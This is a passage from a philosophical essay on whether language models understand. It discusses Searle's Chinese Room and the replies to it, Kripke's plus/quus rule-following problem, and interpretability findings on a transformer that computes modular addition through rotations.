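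The lookup machine is a difficulty for this approach, since it too would name the capital of France and discuss the city for an hour. Cappelen and Dever could fairly reply that evidence does not have to be infallible, since we credit strangers with understanding after a few sentences without first ruling out a recording. But Block's chess player shows that such credit can be lost. The grandmasters are right to admire his play until they learn how he does it, and then they have good reason to stop. Similarly, a conversation can justify presuming that a language model understands "red", but a discovery about how it produces its answers could overturn that presumption. Cappelen and Dever deny that research on a network's mechanisms can reveal its mental states. They may be right that such research cannot establish understanding by itself, but it has already helped to rule out the possibility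 that language models only play back stored answers.

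## The Chinese Room: answering by rules without knowing the language

Block's lookup machine fails to think because of how it produces its answers, so someone could agree with Block and still believe that a better program would understand. John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denied that any program could. He let his opponents choose any program and argued that a person could follow it without understanding the language.

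Searle's main example was a program that the computer scientist Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, people will say that he did not, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle was attacking "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the stories, and that its program explains how people understand them. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of such programs as tools for studying the mind.

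Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

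The people outside the room also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he knows that the English story is about a hamburger and has no idea that the Chinese one is. The comparison sets a clear case of understanding beside a clear case without it. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he could follow stories in French less well than in English, and in German less well still. But he said that he understood no Chinese at all, just as his car understands nothing.

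Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since in the thought experiment he runs the program and does not understand Chinese. He also thought nobody had given a reason to believe that running a program even contributes to understanding English, though he allowed that it might.

The rulebook cannot be a list of answers like Block's tape. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that someone outside might ask, in Chinese, for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567. The book must therefore contain a method of addition, which the man would carry out without knowing that he was adding. This makes the room a less obvious case of stupidity than the tape, because its rules give correct answers to questions their writers never thought of.

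The man also differs from a computer in that he already has the concept HAMBURGER and lacks only a connection between it and the Chinese word. A computer running Schank's program understands no other language, so if the Chinese symbols mean nothing to it, it understands nothing at all.

### Syntax and semantics

In 1984 Searle restated the argument with three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

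- Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
- Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
- Syntax by itself does not constitute semantic content and is not sufficient for it.

Searle concluded that programs by themselves do not constitute minds and are not sufficient for them. "Syntax" here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics" means what they stand for. The room supports the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, because the man in it has all the syntax but does not know what the symbols mean.

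Searle's critics rarely deny that minds have contents. Supporters of the systems reply or the virtual mind reply deny that the room shows syntax to be insufficient, because something other than the man may understand. Supporters of the brain simulator reply say that syntax is sufficient, at least for a program that copies a brain closely enough. The robot reply is compatible with all three premises, and its supporters add that a program with the right connections to the world could understand. Supporters of the other minds reply reject the conclusion without singling out a premise, because the same standard would make us doubt that other people understand.

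Some critics object to describing programs as purely formal. A program printed on paper does nothing, but a running computer is a physical system in which millions of transistors change one another's states. The philosopher David Chalmers made the point with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

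Searle had a partial answer in the 1980 paper. The same program could run on another machine that lacks the first computer's physical effects, so those effects don't come from the program. In the parody's terms, a cook who follows the recipe with sand instead of flour won't get a cake. But all machines that run the program share a pattern of causes, in which certain states lead to certain others. If meaning depends on that pattern, changing the materials makes no difference. The argument therefore has to assume that meaning depends on the materials, as a cake's crumbliness depends on its ingredients.

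Searle later made a more radical claim, that something is a computer only if an observer interprets it as one. He suggested that some pattern in the movements of a wall's molecules matches the word processor WordStar. Block, Chalmers and others replied that a computer must also be something that *would* have gone into different states if someone had typed something different, and the wall fails this test. Their reply seems decisive, and it confirms that running a program depends on causes and not only on interpretation.

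### The man and the system

According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the system made up of the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols does. Alan Turing had described a similar arrangement in 1948, a "paper machine" for playing chess. Someone who had never heard of chess could follow its written instructions and produce sensible moves. That person would not know how to play chess, but the person and the instructions together might still be playing it.

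Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room to work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle was embarrassed to give even this answer, because he found it absurd that a person who doesn't understand Chinese could understand it in combination with bits of paper.

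The answer relies on the inference that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does either. Such inferences can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland about catching a cricket ball. Parts of a fielder's brain may solve tensor equations to work out where the ball will land, though the fielder could not solve one himself. In the same way, something in the man's head might understand Chinese even though he does not.

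Searle considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

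The point about stomachs works only against someone who thinks that any program is enough for understanding. Searle's opponents believe that the *right* program is enough, and nobody has suggested that stomachs run it. His description of the Chinese subsystem is also questionable, because it describes what the man knows about the symbols, and the two sides disagree about whether the subsystem knows more. But Searle was right that the systems reply gives no positive reason to think that the system understands. The system's good answers cannot settle the matter, since he invented the example to show that good answers are not enough. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* blames this deadlock on the lack of a definition of understanding. Both sides argue about who or what understands without defining the term, so Searle can always say that a proposed case is not real understanding.

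### A second mind in the room

After memorising the rules, the man would still be very unlike a normal bilingual person. When a bilingual woman learns in French that the bridge has closed, she can warn her neighbours in English. If someone told the man in Chinese that his house was on fire, he might write an appropriately alarmed reply but do nothing about the fire. Block and the philosopher David Cole compared such a man to someone with multiple personalities, where two people share one head and only one of them knows Chinese.

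This comparison leads to the virtual mind reply, which holds that a running program might create a mind that is neither the man nor the whole system. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky gave an early version of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole supported the reply by considering what conversation with the room would be like. Schank's programs answered only a few questions about restaurants, but a room that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be true of Searle or express his opinions. If the program also handled Korean, it might describe a different life in Korean and deny knowing any Chinese. One mind could not both know Chinese and be ignorant of it, so there would seem to be two, and neither could be the mind of the man running both.

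Cole's argument shows that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it need not be Searle. Searle's not understanding Chinese therefore does not prove that nobody does. But the argument does not show that a second mind exists. A novelist can write letters from two characters who have different memories and speak different languages without creating a second mind.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin thought that Searle never adequately answered this reply. The physicist Roger Penrose tried to answer it for him by imagining the whole population of India carrying out the program. Penrose found it very implausible that their work could produce a disembodied understanding without affecting anyone's consciousness. Cole had already given an example that counts against this intuition. If each of your neurons were conscious, they might find it just as implausible that their combined work produced someone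 who understands English, when none of them did. In both examples, the parts of a system judge what the whole can do, and they are in a poor position to know.

### Giving the computer a body

According to the robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, a computer would understand its words if they were connected with things. Most people who know what a hamburger is have seen one, and a computer could have similar contact with the world if it were placed in a robot. The robot would see through a television camera and use its arms and legs to walk about, hammer nails and eat.

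Searle first observed that the robot reply gives up the claim that thinking is only a matter of manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs, but nobody has told him so. To him they are just more symbols, and he still doesn't know which ones refer to hamburgers.

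Fodor replied in 1980 that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of causal connection between symbols and things, but that this does not show that every connection would be wrong. He admitted that nobody yet knew exactly what kind was needed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1991 he had changed his answer to Searle and held that the man does not run the program at all, because in a real computer one symbol causes the next without a person in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism of his argument, and complained that Fodor had given no argument for it.

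Fodor's earlier reply was better. A causal theory of meaning does not require anyone inside the robot to know where the symbols come from. When the father looks at his daughter's rash, signals travel from his eyes to the back of his brain, and no cell there knows what caused them. Searle's version of the robot shows that the man inside wouldn't learn what the symbols mean, but nobody had claimed that he would. The robot's actions aren't his either. If it damaged a city while he sat inside following the rules, nobody could fairly blame him.

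Searle rejected causal theories of this kind because he thought that meaning was subjective and connected with consciousness. Imagining the man inside a robot cannot settle that disagreement about the nature of meaning. The robot reply also leaves open how directly a system must be connected with things, and therefore whether a program could get that connection from other people's writing.

### Water pipes and functionalism

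The brain simulator reply concerns a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. Defenders of the reply argue that anyone who denies that the program understands the story must explain how she does.

Searle answered by having the man in the room operate water pipes instead of shuffling symbols. The pipes are connected in the same way as the neurons in the woman's brain. When a question arrives, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and the answer comes out of the pipes. Searle thought that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese and that, as before, the man could do it all in his imagination and still not understand. In Searle's view, the simulation copies the pattern of the neurons' firing but not their power to produce thoughts.

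He also found the reply odd coming from believers in strong AI, who had promised an account of the mind that did not depend on how the brain works. Their promise rested on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does within a system, whatever the system is made of. A doorstop is anything that holds a door open, whether it is wood or brick. Similarly, a functionalist might say that pain is whatever state injuries typically cause and creatures try to get rid of. A Martian with no neurons could then be in pain. Computational functionalists add that a mental state is defined by its role in processing information, so a computer with the right program could have thoughts.

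Functionalism is easy to confuse with behaviourism, which defines mental states by how they dispose someone to behave. A behaviourist has to attribute the same mental states to any two systems that would always act alike. A functionalist also considers how inner states affect one another, and so can deny that Block's lookup machine thinks, however well it talks. The philosopher Georges Rey accused Searle of overlooking this difference. The charge is only partly fair. Searle described almost nothing of the program's structure in the first version of his story, but he let his opponents specify the program as well as the answers. The water pipes are a better test of functionalism, because their parts affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do.

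Block had raised a similar difficulty in 1978. He imagined giving every person in China a list of telephone numbers to call whenever their phone rang, so that the calls followed the same pattern as the signals between neurons in someone in pain. It is hard to believe that the nation as a whole would then be in pain while no one in it was. Block was mainly concerned with experience, but the example can be adapted to understanding.

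In the original story, Searle could report that he understood no Chinese, but he cannot report whether the pipes understand it. He relies instead on the impression that pipes are the wrong sort of thing to think. Leibniz had a similar impression three centuries ago. He imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around inside it as in a mill, and observed that the visitor would find only parts pushing one another. A visitor to an enlarged brain would see no clearer sign of thought.

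The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland gave a reason to distrust such impressions. If someone waves a magnet in a dark room, the room stays dark, but it would be a mistake to conclude that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker adds that the magnet's waves are too slow for us to see as light, and that Searle similarly slows thinking down until we no longer recognise it. If a language model used a trillion weights to produce each piece of text, a man doing one multiplication a second would need more than 30,000 years to produce a single piece. This suggests that we should not trust our sense of what such a process could amount to, though it doesn't show that slow thought is impossible.

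In another argument against Searle, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to the same signals in the same way. The person would go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view, the words would at some stage stop meaning anything to him. Nobody would notice the change, and he would keep insisting that he understood. Searle could accept this result, but he would need some reason other than the chips themselves to believe that the meaning had gone.

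### Judging other people

According to the other minds reply, we can tell that other people understand Chinese, or anything else, only by their behaviour, so if a computer behaves in the same way, we should credit it with understanding too. Searle answered that the issue is what he is attributing to people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He argued that it cannot be just computation and its output, because these can occur without any mental state.

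Searle is right that using words correctly is only evidence of understanding, just as a thermometer reading is only evidence of a fever. But his further claim, that a system can use words correctly without understanding them, is what the Chinese Room was supposed to prove. This answer therefore depends on his replies to the other objections.

Searle accepted that behaviour is evidence. If a robot had a computer modelled on a human brain and behaved just like a person, he agreed that we would find it irresistible to say that it had thoughts, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he argued that we would stop saying so if we learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols he didn't understand. Similarly, we stop crediting Block's chess player with his moves when we learn that he takes them from other people, but those people's skill explains the moves. The man in the robot has no one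 else choosing the words for him, unless the program brings about something that does.

Searle also thought that we credit dogs with thoughts partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours, and so presumably the same sort of inner causes. That gives him a reason to treat people differently from computers, but it wouldn't help with Martians, who he allowed might have minds despite a different chemistry. Until somebody discovers which features of brains matter, we couldn't tell from the Martians' chemistry whether they had minds.

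Some critics argue that Searle's view makes understanding useless. Natural selection depends on what animals do, so if a creature without understanding could do all the same things, it is puzzling that understanding evolved. Searle has a reasonable answer. Birds fly by flapping their wings, even though aeroplanes fly without flapping. Similarly, understanding could cause intelligent behaviour in people, even if something else could cause it in a machine.

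William Rapaport (2025) argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. He may be right about how people will come to treat such systems. But whether a model has the concept of a hamburger is a question about the model, and we can't answer it by describing our attitude to it.

### The causal powers of brains

Searle believed that some machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think. He held that thought is a biological phenomenon, like digestion, and that any other machine capable of it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet. Whether a different chemistry could produce thought was, for him, an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could take place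 without chlorophyll.

Searle did not say which powers these were. He even called the requirement trivial, since it means only that anything that produces thought must be able to produce thought. It therefore gives no reason to prefer neurons to silicon. Later writers in this tradition have kept the question open. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, restates Searle's criticisms of computational theories but agrees that a non-biological system could have a mind if it had the right physical dynamics. Other philosophers and scientists restrict consciousness to living things. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) argues that no evidence could support the versions of this view that treat biology as "intrinsically" special.

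The comparison with rain is also of limited help. An artificial heart isn't biological, but it really pumps blood. Chalmers proposed that a simulation of something is also a real instance of it when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that neither a film of a brain nor a lookup table is conscious, but denies that this tells us anything about a machine with the same causal organisation as a brain. We can't use either rain or hearts as a model until we know whether understanding depends on organisation alone, which was the original question.

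Searle's later work suggests that his real concern was conscious experience. The 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing and is mostly about intentionality, the way thoughts are *about* things. But in 2010 he said he had shown that a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had come to distinguish the original intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of words. A sentence on a menu is about hamburgers only because people read it that way, while a thought about hamburgers doesn't need anyone to interpret it. He seems to have held that a state can have original intentionality only if it is at least potentially conscious. On that view, a computer that could not be conscious would have only derived intentionality.

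If Searle was right, nothing without experience could have concepts. But the accounts of concepts discussed so far, from Geach's account based on abilities to Brandom's based on inferences, do not require experience, and Frege distinguished senses from sensations. This does not prove that a creature with no experience could have concepts, but it means Searle has to explain what experience adds.

The Chinese Room gives little support to the view that understanding depends on a feeling of comprehension. If the man began to have a warm feeling of comprehension whenever he saw the symbol for a hamburger, he still would not know what it meant. He has no way of connecting the symbol with hamburgers or with his other thoughts about food, and this explains why he doesn't understand it without mentioning how anything feels. Conversely, someone might hear the question "What is the sum of 5 and 7?",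 have the experience of understanding a different question, and correctly answer "12". If this happened every time, and she used the numbers correctly in everything else, it would be strange to deny that she understood "5" and "7".

Searle could reply that such connections produce understanding only in a being that is already conscious. The examples cannot rule this out, because everyone in them is conscious. But this is a further claim about minds, and the Chinese Room does not establish it. Some defenders of machine minds avoid the issue. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that Cappelen and Dever's argument that language models have minds is neutral on whether the models are conscious.

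### Networks without a rulebook

Schank's team wrote its program by hand, but the rules a language model follows result from training and may surprise the model's makers. In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim (2026) argues that the Chinese Room is persuasive because we picture a person with a fixed rulebook and a process whose workings are hidden, and that it becomes less persuasive when this picture no longer fits.

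*The Flashcard Sorter* (Brinz, 2025) makes the most careful argument that the Chinese Room still applies. In it, a volunteer in a research study receives parcels of boxes, each containing about 12,000 picture cards. Every day he sets one box aside and uses a book labelled MODEL to fill a new box based on the others. He compares the new box with the one he set aside, and a second book, labelled TRAINING, tells him how to revise the rules in the first. Later he fills several boxes at a time and receives a single card each morning, which determines how he should revise the rules. Eventually he stops revising them and only sorts cards.

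Then the police arrive and accuse him of explaining to terrorists how to build bombs. They tell him that the pictures are ancient Egyptian numerals and the parcels were questions. Each box represents a word as a long list of numbers, as a language model does. In the first stage of his work he was learning to predict the next word, and in the second he was learning from people's ratings of his answers. The police point out that he gave similar boxes to words with similar meanings and adjusted the box for "trigger" to suit its context. Some of the boxes he trained on even represented pictures of bombs, but he truthfully replies that he did not know he was explaining how to build them.

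Brinz argues that if Searle's argument works against programs like Schank's, it also works against language models, because learning, lists of numbers and pictures do not help the sorter understand. He seems to be right, since a person could carry out any of a network's calculations by hand, including the ones that change its weights. But he does not claim that Searle's argument is sound, and the old objections to it also apply to the new version. The sorter doesn't understand the answers, but that doesn't show that nothing else does.

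The journalist Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that language models have refuted Searle. A model places each word in a space with thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". Wright takes this to be a map of meanings, which neither the man nor his rulebook had. Models that process images can also connect the word "apple" with pictures of apples. Wright proposes that understanding means processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people understand. He does not claim that models have the experience of understanding, which he thinks nobody can test for.

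The map does not directly refute the Chinese Room argument, because the flashcard sorter has the same map in his MODEL book and still has no idea what the boxes mean. The map can support only the claim that the *system* understands, but it makes that claim more informative than it was in 1980, when its defenders could point to little besides the system's answers.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) develop this argument in more detail in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and look for these connections in the activations of trained networks. The simplest kind of understanding they describe involves features, which are directions in a network's activations that respond to one thing under many descriptions. A further kind connects features into facts, and the most advanced replaces many separate facts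 with a principle. They cite "grokking", in which a network mostly memorises its examples for a long time, then suddenly begins to do well on new ones. Changes of this kind typically make the network simpler inside, as if it had replaced many memorised examples with one rule.

Beckmann and Queloz think the same model may work out one answer from a principle and get another from a memorised phrase or a crude statistical pattern, so they do not claim that everything a model does involves understanding. Their view is easier to test than a general verdict on language models because researchers can look at how a model handles a particular task.

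A follower of Searle would say that a feature inside a model is only another meaningless symbol. Beckmann and Queloz accept that a state is not about hamburgers merely because it occurs whenever hamburgers come up. The theories they draw on also require that the state help cause what the model does with the subject, and that it can be used correctly or incorrectly. Experiments that alter a network's activations can test whether a state has the right effects, but they cannot by themselves determine what would count as a mistake.

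## A pupil who learns to add, and what makes it addition

A teacher trains a pupil to write down series of numbers. He learns to start from 0 and add 1, 2 or 3 each time, and she checks his work up to 1000. Then she tells him to keep adding 2, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she objects, he says that he went on in the same way. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who described this pupil in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), suggested that the pupil naturally understands the order as we would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on.

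The pupil has made a mistake, but it is hard to say what makes it one. Everything he wrote before 1000 fits his way of continuing the series as well as it fits his teacher's. She could say that she meant him to write 1002, but she probably never thought about that step, or about the step from 100,034 to 100,036. She might answer that she meant him to write the next number but one every time, and that all the steps follow from this. But they disagree about what follows from the instruction, and he could repeat her words sincerely.

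### "Now I can go on"

Wittgenstein used another example to test the idea that a pupil who understands a series has something in his mind that produces the right numbers. One person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, while a second watches and suddenly exclaims, "Now I can go on!" The second person may have thought of the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Or he may just have recognised the series, or felt that it was easy.

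None of these events is the understanding itself. The formula could occur to someone who didn't know how to use it, and someone else could continue the series correctly with nothing particular in mind. Wittgenstein therefore advised his readers not to think of understanding as a mental process at all. A pain can last all day and get worse in the evening, but it would be odd to ask whether the father has understood the word "rash" continuously since Tuesday. Understanding is more like an ability, and Geach thought concepts were abilities too. Whether the man was right to say "Now I can go on" depends on circumstances, such as whether he had learned algebra, and on what he does next.

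Wittgenstein considered the objection that we talk this way only because we know so little about the brain. If we knew more, perhaps we could look inside a child learning to read and see the connection form. He replied that we assume there must be such a connection because that kind of explanation appeals to us, not because anyone has found it. He thought it made no sense to ask which word a living pupil really read first, since what changed was the pupil's behaviour. He allowed that the question might make sense for a machine like a player piano, which could begin to read when someone connected certain parts.

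### The beetle in the box

People may still feel that they know what a word means by attending to something only they can observe. Wittgenstein, in section 293 of *Philosophical Investigations*, imagined a community in which everyone has a box that only they can look into, and calls what is inside a "beetle". Each person might have a different thing in their box, the thing might keep changing, and some boxes might be empty. If the word "beetle" still has a use in their language, it does not name the thing in the box, and what is in the box makes no difference to that use.

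Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that the word "pain" gets its meaning the way a label does, by being attached to an object that only one person can see. He was not denying that people have pains. Frege had already argued that private ideas are not what people share when they understand a word. Wittgenstein's beetle example suggests that private ideas make no difference to the word's public meaning even if everyone has them. One person may picture columns of figures when she adds and another may picture nothing, and both can mean the same thing by "plus".

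However, the argument depends on the boxes being closed, and researchers can look inside a neural network. It also does not show that what happens inside a speaker is irrelevant to whether he understands. Block's lookup machine is a good reason to think it is relevant.

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned the case of the pupil into a more general problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), though he warned that Wittgenstein might not have approved of his version. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have said 5. He claims that she has always meant "quus", which Kripke defined as follows:

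- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that he is asking what makes it true that the woman's word stood for addition. He allows her a perfect memory and lets her cite any fact about her past behaviour or state of mind. If she still can't find one that rules out quus, he concludes that there isn't one. If there was no fact about what she meant last year, there is also none about what she means now.

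Her past answers do not help, because they agree with both functions. Choosing a number larger than 57 would not help either, since everyone has added only finitely many numbers.

She might say that she had learned a rule and was never guessing from examples. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles and then y marbles, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. But she has also counted only finitely many heaps. Perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which gives 5 whenever one of the original heaps had 57 marbles or more. If she explains "count" by a further rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too.

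An inner formula therefore has the same problem as a spoken one. This is a difficulty for Fodor, because an inner symbol for addition also needs something to make it mean addition. Frege faces the difficulty too. Even if an abstract sense picks out addition, something about the woman must make it true that she grasps this sense and not the one that picks out quaddition.

### What she would have said

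A better answer is that she was disposed to say "125" all along. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said "125", while a person who meant quus would have said "5". This answer also fits theories on which a concept is an inferential role, such as Peacocke's account of "and", because they often define the role by the inferences a thinker is disposed to make.

Kripke had three objections. First, dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can define a new function that agrees with addition for every pair of numbers she could manage and gives 5 for the rest. We can't appeal to what she would answer if she had a much larger brain and a much longer life, because nobody knows what such a person would do, and Kripke remarked that she might go mad. If we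 add that she would carry out her intention to *add* the numbers, we assume what we were supposed to explain.

Second, people make systematic mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a woman, Smith, who always makes mistakes in carrying and so says that 19 + 19 is 28. We would say she is adding badly, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly working out some other function.

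Kripke's last objection was that a disposition concerns what the woman *will* say, whereas the meaning of "plus" determines what she *should* say. He thought almost all the other objections came down to this one. Several philosophers have since denied that meaning imposes obligations, but the difficulty about Smith remains, because a theory of meaning must at least specify which answers are correct.

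Simon Blackburn replied to the first objection by pointing out that ordinary dispositions are not limited to what can happen. A glass is fragile even on a distant star that it could never reach intact. Paul Boghossian answered that we can imagine the glass there without changing it, while the woman could add enormous numbers only if she had a different kind of brain. With a brain the size of the universe, she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion. Boghossian seems right that the cases differ.

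David Lewis's simpler reply was that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, while quadding means doing something different. Nothing in the woman amounts to an intention to do something different, so she means addition. Lewis supported this with a theory that some properties are objectively more natural than others and so easier to mean. Boghossian doubted that this kind of naturalness applies to mathematical functions. It is also unclear why a woman who knows at once what she means should have to rely on a comparison between theories. Still, following Lewis, we can check whether a system contains anything that corresponds to the sceptic's exception, at least if the system is simple.

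### When a machine breaks down

Even a machine, whose parts seem to determine what it will do, may not settle the matter. Wittgenstein observed that we talk about machines this way when we idealise them and forget that real parts bend, break and melt. Kripke developed the point in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs from a transcript.

Like any physical device, a calculator will sometimes give a wrong answer, and eventually it will stop working. To say that it computes multiplication, we have to treat these cases as malfunctions. But a machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is *supposed* to do, and we cannot learn that from physics. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product of two numbers below N and 0 otherwise, where N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. Every multiplying machine would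 serve equally well as a nultiplying machine. If one could somehow receive a number above N and printed 0, we could call it either a broken multiplier or a working nultiplier.

To find out which function a calculator computes, we would normally ask what its designers intended. If the calculator had fallen from the sky, we could not ask anyone. Kripke thought functionalists were in this position with the brain, because they explain mental states by the program a brain runs, but no programmer has told us which program that is. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), by Jeff Buechner, describes the problem as a circle, because we must set aside a machine's breakdowns to know which function it computes, but we must already know the function to recognise the breakdowns.

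Stabler replied in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that the standard account of physical computation can avoid the circle. A defender of that account might, for example, describe normal operation in purely physical terms, such as gears that keep their shape and wires that carry current. That works well enough for a machine whose parts we understand, but someone still has to decide that a gear's melting is damage and its turning is normal operation.

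A thing might also have a purpose without a designer. Many philosophers say that the heart is for pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped our ancestors survive. Burgess rejects this, arguing that natural selection involves no agent and therefore no purpose. Beckmann and Queloz are more sympathetic. They cite a proposal that training gives functions to a network's internal states in much the same way, by keeping the states that improve the network's answers. But training, like the pupil's lessons, covers only a finite number of cases, so it is unclear why a state's function would be to add rather than to do something else that matched addition in all of those cases.

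### Agreement with other people

Kripke's own answer, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means addition, but that it doesn't follow that she means nothing. He asked when people are entitled to say "She means addition by 'plus'", rather than what would make it true. They are entitled to say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough and her wrong answers look like ordinary miscalculations. We say such things because it is useful to know whom to trust. A customer who asks a grocer for five red apples, for example, relies on the grocer to count the way the customer does.

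On this view, a person considered in isolation cannot follow a rule. If Robinson Crusoe had been alone since birth, any use of his word "green" that seemed right to him would be right, so the word "right" would have no content. If he lived among other people, he could be confident that he was using "green" correctly and still be wrong.

Blackburn objected that a community has the same problem as Crusoe. Its members also have finite dispositions, so everything they will ever say is consistent with their all meaning some variant of quus. And if Crusoe has no standard beyond what seems right to him, it is hard to see why what seems right to everyone should be a better one. Crusoe could at least compare his present use of a word with his notes from last year. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker added that a practice in Wittgenstein's sense requires doing the same thing regularly, but doesn't require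 more than one person. They also thought the sceptic's conclusion refuted itself, because if no word means anything, neither do the words he uses to state it.

John McDowell traced the problem to the sceptic's undefended assumption that one must interpret an instruction before one can understand it. If that were so, each interpretation would itself need interpreting. But a trained person who sees "+2" after 1000 writes 1002 without interpreting anything. McDowell's diagnosis explains why adding more inner formulas doesn't help. It does not explain what makes 1002 the right number, and he did not think anyone could explain that without already talking about meaning and rules. Kripke had called a similar position "desperate", because it leaves the state of meaning something by a word mysterious.

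Kripke's answer convincingly describes how people judge one another's use of "plus", but it seems to move the problem of what makes an answer correct from one person to many. This weakens an argument by Fenoglio, who takes Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to show that no fact about an isolated system determines whether it is following a norm. If the discussion does show this, Blackburn's objection suggests that facts about a community's behaviour do not determine it either.

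### A network that adds by rotation

The sceptic let the woman cite any fact about herself, but hardly anyone knows in detail how a brain adds. Researchers do know how some small networks add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied transformers (the kind of network on which language models are built) that had learned "modular" addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because one subtracts 12 when the total passes 12. A follow-up study, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), used a clock with 113 hours, on which 68 + 57 is 12, because 125 − 113 = 12.

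The network treats each number as a rotation. In the simplest version of its method, one step is 360° ÷ 113, or about 3.19°, so 68 is a turn of 216.6° and 57 is a turn of 181.6°. Together they make 398.2°, which is one full turn plus 38.2°, or 12 steps.

The network does this with the sines and cosines of the angles. It combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

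For 68 and 57 this gives (−0.802 × −1.000) − (−0.597 × −0.028), or about 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by how closely its angle matches the result. On this circle, 11 and 13 are so close to 12 that they score almost as well. The network therefore uses several circles with steps of different sizes, and only 12 scores highly on all of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight of these step sizes, or frequencies.

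Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the network's weights and activations, and by removing parts of the calculation to see how its answers changed. Their evidence is directly relevant to the sceptic's challenge because modular addition is rather like quus, in that it agrees with ordinary addition only when the total is below 113. Someone who had seen only small sums could not tell which of the two the network was computing, but knowing about the circles would let them predict that 68 and 57 would give 12. So an inner mechanism can distinguish functions that past answers do not. The evidence also supports Lewis's reply, since nothing in the rotations treats numbers from 57 upwards differently.

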